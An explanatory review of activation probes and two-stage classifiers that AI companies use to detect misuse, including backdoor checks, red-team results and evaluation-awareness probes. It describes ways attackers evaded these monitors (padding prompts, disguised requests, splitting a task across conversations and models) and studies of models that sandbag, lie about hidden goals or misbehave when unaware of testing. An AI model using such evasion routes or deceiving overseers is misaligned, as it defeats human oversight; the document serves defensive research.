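Both comparison methods can fail if the trusted model is itself compromised. Subtraction cancels out a backdoor that was already in the original model and that fine-tuning left unchanged. A copy that starts from a model with the same backdoor may reproduce the suspect model's activations even on inputs that contain the trigger.

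### Does reading weights help someone who only operates a model?

A company that runs a downloaded model can scan its weights once, before deployment. Because the weights stay fixed, a scan can't identify which conversation is the problem. Even *Watch the Weights* has to read activations for that. None of these studies used weights to predict which ordinary answers would be wrong.

Repeated scans would make sense if someone could alter the weights while the model was running. Yu and colleagues mention attacks that flip individual bits in a computer's memory, and their scanner is fast enough to run continually. But an operator with a trusted copy of the weights can compare the running weights with it, which would reveal any alteration, including one that doesn't look like a backdoor.

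Operators who use other people's fine-tuned models have the most to gain from these checks. In July 2025, Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The original is public, so anyone can subtract its weights from those of a fine-tuned version. A company that fine-tunes a model itself, or pays a contractor to do it, can do the same if it keeps the original. Customers of a hosted model would have to rely on the provider to run these checks.

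## How well do probes perform in live commercial services?

A company that hosts a language model already computes the model's activations for every conversation, so adding a probe that reads them costs very little. Anthropic and Google both use probes to look for misuse of their models, and both published details in January 2026.

### Why a probe needs a second check

When misuse is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real cases. If 100 out of a million exchanges are harmful, a probe that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones.

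Suppose the flagged exchanges then go to a slower, more accurate detector that keeps 95% of the true alarms and 0.5% of the false ones.

| Stage | Exchanges examined | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1,000,000 | 95 | 9,999 |
| Second detector | 10,094 | 90 | 50 |

False alarms fall from 9,999 to 50, and the expensive second detector runs on only about 1% of the traffic, but the service misses ten harmful exchanges instead of five. The second detector can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe misses, so it makes sense to set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms at that stage.

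The 0.5% in this calculation may be too low, because it has to hold for harmless exchanges that the probe has already wrongly flagged, and these are harder than average to classify. If both detectors wrongly flag questions like a chemistry teacher's for the same reason, the second one removes far fewer false alarms than its usual error rate suggests. Two detectors with different weaknesses therefore work better together than two similar ones.

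### What a probe costs compared with a text monitor

The usual alternative to a probe is a text monitor, but running a second language model on every conversation is expensive. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, gives the example of using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which adds about 25% to the cost of running the service. The researchers trained several detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons. The compute figures below are illustrative because the real ones depend on confidential details of the models.

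| Detector | Extra compute | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation of the prompt | 0.1% | Worse than a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average over tokens | 0.1% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Much the same as the moving average |
| Copy of the model's last layer, retrained | 4.25% | About the same as a separate model costing 25% |

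The third detector adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether it contains harmful biological information, and reads the activation there. The fourth shares every layer with the main model except the last, which the researchers retrained to answer "harmful" or "not".

They compared detection using the area under the ROC curve only for false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, with extra weight on the low rates, because the ordinary AUROC also counts thresholds that no live service would use.

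The cost of a two-stage system is easy to calculate:

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

Here f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second stage. With a probe at 0.1%, a separate model at 25% and f at 5%, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 25%, or 1.35%. In the study's tests, where the second stage was as large as the guarded model, a good first stage cut computation more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Some two-stage systems did slightly better than the second stage alone, apparently because the two stages made different mistakes.

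That advantage might disappear against a determined attacker, because a harmful prompt that gets past the low-compute first stage never reaches the second. The researchers generated about 4,000 of the harmful test prompts from a fixed set of dangerous questions. Another 2,500 came from people trying to defeat other classifiers on other models, so the results don't show how the probes would perform against someone targeting them specifically.

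### How Anthropic's probe scores a reply as the model writes it

The next version did face direct attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe screens every exchange while the model is writing. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained to recognise such requests reads the prompt and reply together.

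At each token t, the probe computes a score from the activations ψ_t:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

ψ_t can combine the activations of several layers into one long list. In tests on the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, a probe that read all the layers let through about 1.4% of a fixed collection of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. The production probe reads the activations of Sonnet 4.5.

The probe takes very little compute to run. For an open model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

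Scoring every token creates many chances for a false alarm, since one odd token could stop a harmless reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore trained the probe on the average score over 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the average is −3.25, so the spike does not trigger a false alarm. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is 2, which is steady evidence of harm. In use, the probe keeps a running average weighted toward recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

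Training raises another problem, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one of them goes on to ask about a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe to give the shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful, though there is nothing wrong with it. The researchers dealt with this by weighting the loss at each token:

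w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z / τ)

Here z is the averaged score, the sum runs over all tokens in the exchange, and τ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. The tests used τ = 1. At that setting, if an exchange had only two scores, −3 at the opening and 3 later, their weights would be about 0.2% and 99.8%.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with these weights |
|---|---|---|
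| Harmful | 1.55 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.55 | 3.04 |

The loss barely penalizes the probe for calling the opening of a harmful exchange harmless, but in a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm dominates the loss. That suits a live service, where one alarm can cut off a reply. In the tests, the smoothing and the weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them worked best.

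For an escalated exchange, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −5, the result is −0.6, so a low classifier score can outweigh a fairly confident probe score. In the tests on Sonnet 4, combining a probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. The combination also did better than two text classifiers together, whose scores agreed with each other more closely than with the probe's. The researchers chose the best mix for each pair of detectors on the same attacks they used for testing, which makes the results look a little better than they should, but a plain average of the probe and Haiku classifier scores worked almost as well. The probe alone nearly matched the Haiku classifier at stopping attacks, but flagged more harmless scientific questions.

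### A month of real traffic

From December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of those exchanges, so the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. If the service had relied on the probe alone at this threshold, it would have refused about one request in 18.

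The 0.05% figure covers all queries, although Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, presents it as a refusal rate on harmless ones. The two rates are almost the same if harmful requests are rare enough, but we can't tell from the figure how many of the 500 flags per million exchanges were correct. If 100 exchanges in a million were harmful and the system caught them all, 400 of the 500 flags would still be false alarms.

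The paper compares the new system with three others that don't use a probe. The first has separate text classifiers for prompts and replies, the second has one classifier that reads both, and the third puts a smaller text classifier in front of a larger one.

| System | Relative compute | Queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
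| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The system with the probe needs the least compute, about an eighth of what the next-lowest system needs. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first system of this kind, which the company described in 2025.

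The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was published for the 2025 system. The newer paper's own version of that design refused only 0.073% of queries, and two of the systems without a probe refused fewer than the system with one.

Anthropic paid people to attack the system to test its security. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. After 30 hours, they found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They found no attack that worked on all eight questions.

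This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weak evidence that the probe made it harder to break. If serious vulnerabilities were as common as in the system with two text classifiers in sequence, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 on average, and would find one or none nearly half the time. Even at the oldest design's rate, they would find one or none about one time in nine. The comparison is even less certain because attempts by the same person tend to succeed or fail together. The paid programme also found no attack that worked on all eight questions against the system with two text classifiers, but experts outside the programme found some.

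### Why long prompts hid attacks from Google's probes

Google DeepMind studied a different kind of misuse, requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only users' prompts. Cyberattack requests are hard for any detector to identify because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. A request to explain a famous data breach, for example, may come from a student.

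The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose a harmful request contains 20 tokens that score 4 each, and every other token scores −1. In a 40-token prompt, the average is (80 − 20) / 40, or 1.5, and the probe raises an alarm. If someone puts the same request into a 900,000-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the request.

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts that combined a short request with large amounts of code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. An averaging probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of the attacks in long ones.

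One solution is to score short stretches of text and keep the highest score. The probe that the team selected for further tests looks at every run of ten tokens and computes a weighted average for each:

window score = Σ (α_j · v_j) / Σ α_j

Here v_j is the score of token j, and α_j is a learned weight that determines how much that token counts. The selected probe uses ten sets of learned weights. In the example above, the highest window score is 4, however long the prompt is. This probe missed 3% of attacks in long prompts, although it too was trained only on short ones.

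The idea of taking the highest average over short windows came from McKenzie and colleagues (2025), who used probes to detect high-stakes conversations. They also tried probes as the first stage of a two-stage system. Their probes combine the token scores into one classification of a whole text, whereas Anthropic's probe updates its classification as the reply is generated.

Taking the maximum score can cause more false alarms on longer prompts, because they contain more harmless passages that might score high. A prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 separate ten-token windows. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of a false peak, about 9% of such prompts would raise a false alarm. The moving-average probe that did well in Anthropic's 2025 study also uses its highest score, and it had this problem in Google's tests. On long prompts, it missed only 1.7% of attacks but flagged 13.6% of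 harmless prompts.

Training on long prompts also works. A probe that takes a weighted average over the whole prompt missed 88% of long attacks when trained on short prompts and 1.3% when trained on long ones. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the training hardware's memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive.

### Did the probes beat language models?

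Kramár and colleagues also asked three Gemini models to judge whether each prompt was an attack. The table shows some of their results. "Disguised attacks" are harmful requests that another model rewrote to look innocent.

| Detector | Overall error | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |
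| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 33.9% |
| Weighted-average probe trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Window probe, keeping the highest single tokens | 2.50% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 22.0% | 23.0% |
| Selected window probe | 2.64% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% |
| Averaging linear probe | 6.18% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |

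In the paper's figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have a lower overall error than any probe. The probes did beat Flash Lite, the smallest of the three models. The paper's text nevertheless states that the window probe keeping the highest single tokens outperforms all the language models.

The overall error is a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic far more heavily than missed attacks. The paper gives the ratio as ten to one, but its totals match a ratio of 25 to one. With a ratio of ten to one, the probe would have a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Pro but still a higher one than Flash. Many of these figures are highly uncertain, so a small difference in overall error is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

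Probes perform nearly as well as these models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but they are less reliable when an attacker disguises the purpose of a request. The selected probe missed 42.5% of the disguised attacks, about twice as many as Flash missed. It also flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts, or 7,000 false alarms per million.

Google's solution, like Anthropic's, was to combine a probe with a language model, but Google's version uses two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Anthropic's probe can't block anything on its own. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone. A combination could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, though again the margins of error overlap.

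Probe design mattered much more than luck in training. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starts. Choosing the run that did best on separate data typically lowered the error by 0.3 percentage points, while switching from the averaging probe to the best design lowered it by about 4. They also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. One of these probes had an overall error of 2.53%, close to that of the best human designs.

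Google DeepMind reports that these findings helped it deploy probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini, but the error rates above come from test collections rather than live traffic. The study covers only prompts, so it doesn't show whether a probe could catch an attack partway through the model's reply. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

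### Probes in Anthropic's newer models

Anthropic has since extended its two-stage design from weapons to cybersecurity. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, a probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a trained language model. The probe and the language model together determine whether to block the request. On most Anthropic products, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer.

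On a benchmark in which the model tries to exploit flaws in a web browser, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 turns out of a maximum of 300. A long task gives the detectors many chances to flag an attempt, but the model can do some of the work first.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could retry up to 400 times and go back to an earlier point whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their own default safeguards.

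Human attackers had some success. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a way to get answers to single harmful questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete one. In a public contest to attack Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, about 100,000 attempts produced two successes, each limited to one task. Contestants could not fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block.

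Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, describes the same two stages with one difference in wording. The probe now escalates traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity, which sounds broader than "suspicious". OpenAI has used a similar first stage, but with a text classifier in place of a probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe OpenAI's system as a fast model that checks whether content concerns biology, followed by a more compute-intensive model that assesses only the content that does.

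Testers at Trajectory Labs worked with Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours and sent it more than 6,500 requests, but did not get a complete working attack from it alone. In four sessions they did get one by collecting harmless-looking pieces from Fable 5.1 and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. A detector that judges each conversation separately is poorly suited to catching this, because no single conversation needs to contain a harmful request. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable's help.

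These tests all measure the safeguards together, including the model's own refusals. They show that a system with a probe can resist skilled attackers for days, but not how much the probe contributes compared with the text classifier behind it.

### When a false alarm is a matter of policy

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive programming work than Fable 5, but still more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. The company deliberately keeps a wider safety margin for Fable, within which the system blocks requests that are probably harmless.

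Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 because it didn't yet have a classifier precise enough to separate medical questions from dangerous ones. In August, it rewrote the rules that define forbidden content and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in tests these changes cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Users could now ask about their lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, including for professional researchers.

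The announcement discusses the classifiers in general and doesn't mention probes, but the lesson applies to them too. A detector learns what to block from its training labels. If the labels count all of virology as forbidden, a detector that blocks a vaccine researcher is working as intended, and a better way of reading activations wouldn't help. A published false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which requests the company counted as harmless.

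Anthropic still applies strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards to Claude Fable 5.2, according to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026). Customers with a legitimate need can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser restrictions.

### Asking the model about its own conversation

Services can now screen every conversation with little compute without using probes. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. The assessment covers whether there was a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved and whether Claude refused. It also includes a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

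A separate text monitor has to process the whole conversation. Here, the model has already processed it and the results are still in memory, so the only extra work is reading the instruction and writing a few tokens. The probe with an added question in Anthropic's 2025 study saved computation in much the same way, but it read the answer from the activations instead of having the model write it.

Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another language model, which also makes mistakes. They can't be compared directly with the results for probes, which come from different subjects and test data.

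A 1% false positive rate is too high for a system that refuses requests but workable for one that ranks conversations for later review. Self-assessment also happens after the reply, so unlike a probe, it can't stop a harmful answer. But it covers many kinds of harm at once and gives a reason that a reviewer can check. Zhang and colleagues report that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. They expect it to improve as models do, whereas a probe has to be retrained for each new model.

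### Monitoring outside the companies that build the models

A bank or hospital that runs a downloadable model on its own computers could build the same kind of two-stage system. So far, the public evidence for this is mostly research, such as the proposal by Barclays analysts Tatsat and Shater. Other banks can't use a proposal to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

A bank can't use the figures from Anthropic and Google to predict how well a probe would work on its own traffic, because they concern weapons and cyberattacks among those companies' users. It would need labelled examples of the misuse it cares about and a trial on its own traffic, like Anthropic's month of shadow deployment. Even without labels, a trial would show how often the probe escalates a conversation, and so how much the second stage would cost. Someone would have to read the final alarms to find out how many are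 real.

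## Does a detector read the model's computation or surface features of the text?

A probe for harmful prompts can score well by detecting a surface feature of the text, just as a correctness probe can by measuring answer length. If every harmful prompt in the training data is a question and every harmless one is an instruction, a probe can score perfectly by detecting questions. Such a probe will flag harmless questions and miss harmful instructions.

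Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the content is harmful and 0 if not. The second is 3 for a question and 0 for an instruction. A probe is trained on harmful questions, at (1, 3), and harmless instructions, at (0, 0). As in the earlier trivia study, its weights are the difference between the two groups' averages, (1, 3), and it measures from the midpoint between those averages, (0.5, 1.5). A harmful instruction, at (1, 0), scores 1 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1.5) = −4, so the probe classifies it as harmless.

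| Prompt | Activation | Score after one-sided training | Score after balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | (1, 3) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless instruction | (0, 0) | −5 | −0.5 |
| Harmful instruction | (1, 0) | −4 | 0.5 |
| Harmless question | (0, 3) | 4 | −0.5 |

For the last column, the training data contains equal numbers of all four kinds. The two averages then differ only in the first number, the weights become (1, 0), and the probe classifies every prompt correctly. The activations contained the information about danger all along, but the one-sided data didn't separate it from the format.

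### What a good score leaves open

A probe can decode a property from the activations even if the model doesn't use that property, and the probe may not work on new kinds of data. If we set h2's output weight to 0 in the small network from the first section, a probe on h2 still detects whether x1 is greater than x2, but h2 no longer affects the output.

Researchers interpret a probe's decoding score by comparing it with simpler baselines. A classifier that only counts words or measures the prompt's length shows what score is possible from surface features alone. Researchers also test a randomly chosen direction in the activations to see how well an arbitrary direction would score.

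In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced the control task, a version of the random-label check from the first section. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe that predicts the labels well must be flexible enough to memorise words. But a control task wouldn't reveal the flaw in the question detector above, because the difference between questions and instructions is a real pattern. Finding that flaw requires test data that combines format and content in new ways.

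Researchers can test whether the model uses a property by editing the activation along the probe's direction, as in the multiple-choice study, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

### Malicious-prompt probes that failed on new prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes for malicious prompts on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned from one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless ones. On held-back prompts from the same collections, accuracy was above 98%. The researchers then tried three collections that the probes had not seen. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, with Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, as the harmless training data:

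| Harmful training prompts | Accuracy on familiar data | New harmless prompts flagged (Dolly) | New harmful prompts caught (HarmBench) | New harmful prompts caught (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 99.6% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

A badly placed threshold could explain why the second probe caught so few harmful prompts, but not why it flagged harmless prompts about ten times as often as harmful ones. Across all seven models, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the new harmful prompts. The probes may mostly have been detecting questions. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of instructions, so a probe that detects questions would miss most of AdvBench.

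Wang and colleagues tested in several ways whether probes rely on surface features of the text. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases got 84% to 100% right on data similar to its training data, usually more than 95%, so high accuracy on this data did not require understanding harm. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, already got 94% to 98% right.

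The researchers also had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of harmful prompts while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the originals flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the probes flagged at most 17%. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

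When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. These models could therefore recognise harm, but the probes had not learned to detect whatever the models used to recognise it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference. But they didn't vary the training data in the way the four-row example suggests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had done something close to this in a March 2025 study. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B using HarmBench and Alpaca, which Wang and colleagues also used. First they removed differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Then they added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts, and gave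 others an instruction that made the request innocent, such as to count its words, so the same alarming sentence could appear with either label.

Their linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new datasets with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were not in its training data. The two studies used different models and layers, so the training data may not fully explain the difference between their results. Still, the result shows that a simple probe can detect harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts.

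Adding training data can also give a detector a new surface feature to rely on. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam probes on one to ten real spam emails, plus others written by GPT-4o-mini. A modest number of synthetic emails helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. With ten or twenty times as many, the probes got worse, apparently because they learned the style of the synthetic emails.

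### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest that it is, so a probe that detects evaluation awareness without asking would be valuable.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built such a probe for Llama-3.3-70B. They used pairs of short conversations that asked whether the model was being evaluated and differed only in the answer, yes or no. They took the average difference in activations between the two answers as the probe's direction. They then tested whether the probe could distinguish test prompts from prompts from ordinary use, and compared it with simpler methods.

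| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Length of the prompt | 0.584 |
| Random directions | 0.517 |

These checks rule out some simple explanations, but length and special characters are only two of many surface features. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts the probe classified as tests tended to have more structure, and that it could classify maths questions from real users as tests. The probe's score is also probably a little too high, because they used the same test data to choose the best of 80 layers and to calculate the score.

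*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined this problem in Llama-3.1-8B. Many studies train their probes on exam-style benchmark questions and casual chat, so context and format always vary together. To separate the two, Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite ordinary user requests as exam questions, and also used conversational prompts from a test collection. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

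| Prompts | Usual training | Training with all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style test questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0% | 0% |
| User requests rewritten as exam questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the exam format. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout barely changed its output, so the probe was not relying on tone.

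*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of open models, describes the second probe as recovering a genuine signal of context through better training. But the probe's test prompts came from the same collections as its training prompts, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the rewritten requests, so the probe may have learned to recognise DeepSeek's style. It also classified none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although researchers wrote both collections for testing models.

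Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training groups, so the results show that a probe can pass the length check and still depend on format. They don't refute the results of Nguyen and colleagues, whose training pairs had the same format and differed only in the answer.

### Does changing the activation change the behaviour?

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether Llama used the information their probe found. They told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. If the model's internal representation of being tested contributed to this drop, shifting its activations towards "ordinary use" should restore some of the lost accuracy. Steering with the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss. Adding a sentence to the prompt that suggested ordinary use recovered 83%, raising accuracy to about 51%.

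Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't use this representation when it underperforms. That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The model had explicit instructions to do badly, so whether it was being tested may not have mattered. The researchers also tried only a few steering strengths, and another strength or layer might have had an effect.

Positive results also need controls. Steering with sparse-autoencoder features recovered up to 25% of the accuracy the model lost by underperforming, but an unrelated feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%. Without this control, someone might have concluded that the best feature controlled whether the model deliberately underperformed.

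The evidence that evaluation awareness affects behaviour is better for a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind recounts that when Anthropic's researchers subtracted an evaluation-awareness direction from the model's activations during alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

### Are sparse features better than simple probes?

Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way to avoid shortcuts, because a probe that uses a few interpretable features should have less chance to learn accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of raw activations.

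In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding sparse-feature probes to five ordinary methods improved performance on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from the ordinary methods alone and then from the longer list, and measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of clean training data, they chose a sparse-feature probe on 14 tasks, but average test performance was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone. Adding the probes brought no meaningful improvement when training data was scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

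On eight tasks with unfamiliar data, where readable features should have helped most, the sparse-feature probes often did worse than logistic regression. In one task, a feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after the text was translated into French. Its label was accurate for English, but the feature didn't represent the idea of a living room in every language.

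In one comparison, sparse-feature probes that read every token beat ordinary probes that read only the last token on 19.6% of the tasks. When the ordinary probes could also read every token, the sparse-feature probes won on only 8.7%, so much of their apparent advantage came from the weak baseline.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got a similar result with jailbreaks. Probes that used at least five sparse features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but transferred less well to new ones than the linear probe did. Lost information may be part of the reason. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that its autoencoder kept only 64 active features per token and set nearly everything else to zero.

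Sparse autoencoder features helped researchers find shortcuts. In a task of distinguishing ChatGPT's text from human writing, one feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues then found in the data that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. However, they could have found this without an autoencoder, because an ordinary probe applied to 2.8 million tokens of other text also responded most strongly to punctuation.

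Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in a reply to the Google DeepMind study that these experiments are a poor test of sparse autoencoders. Even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise better, because a classifier that uses few concepts isn't necessarily more robust. Marks thinks a fairer test would have people read the features and remove the irrelevant ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a version of this on three tasks, in which a language model ranked eight features by relevance. Using only the top feature raised the AUROC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, while the third seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the unfamiliar data.

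The negative results concern probes trained with labels. Sparse features have had some success in unsupervised detection, as an earlier section described.

### Do activations contain more than the text?

Even a probe that avoids crude shortcuts may only be judging the text of the conversation, as a good reader could. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much a monitor gains from the activations that produced an answer. They gave four models stories in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, with a hint about which answer the user wanted. When a model gave the hinted answer, a monitor had to determine whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

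The monitor was a small trained addition to the model that read the model's stored activations. For comparison, the researchers trained other monitors on activations recorded when the model reread a slightly altered version of the conversation. They also tried a score based only on how strongly the model had preferred its answer.

| AUROC | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
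| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same conversation, with an added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text, packed into one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased text | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Strength of preference for the answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original activations always performed best, but they beat the strongest altered version by at most 0.014, including in a second task about prompt injection. Most of the monitor's success therefore didn't depend on access to the original run. The monitor may still have relied on the model's computation rather than surface features, because the same model read nearly the same text again and may have repeated much of the original computation.

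The original activations helped more when paraphrasing the story changed whether the hint made a difference. These cases were harder for every method, and the preference score's AUROC fell by as much as 0.275 on them. On Qwen3-14B, the original activations also helped when the monitor had to predict a hint's effect before the model saw the hint. Oldfield and colleagues did not determine where the advantage comes from, and all their questions had only two possible answers.

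Text alone can't distinguish two models that write the same words for different reasons. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues used two models that researchers had trained to have hidden goals. Both models denied having a particular goal, but one of them did have it and was lying. Once the models' reasoning was removed, the transcripts had the same structure and contained the same denial, so a text monitor had no basis for telling them apart. A probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%.

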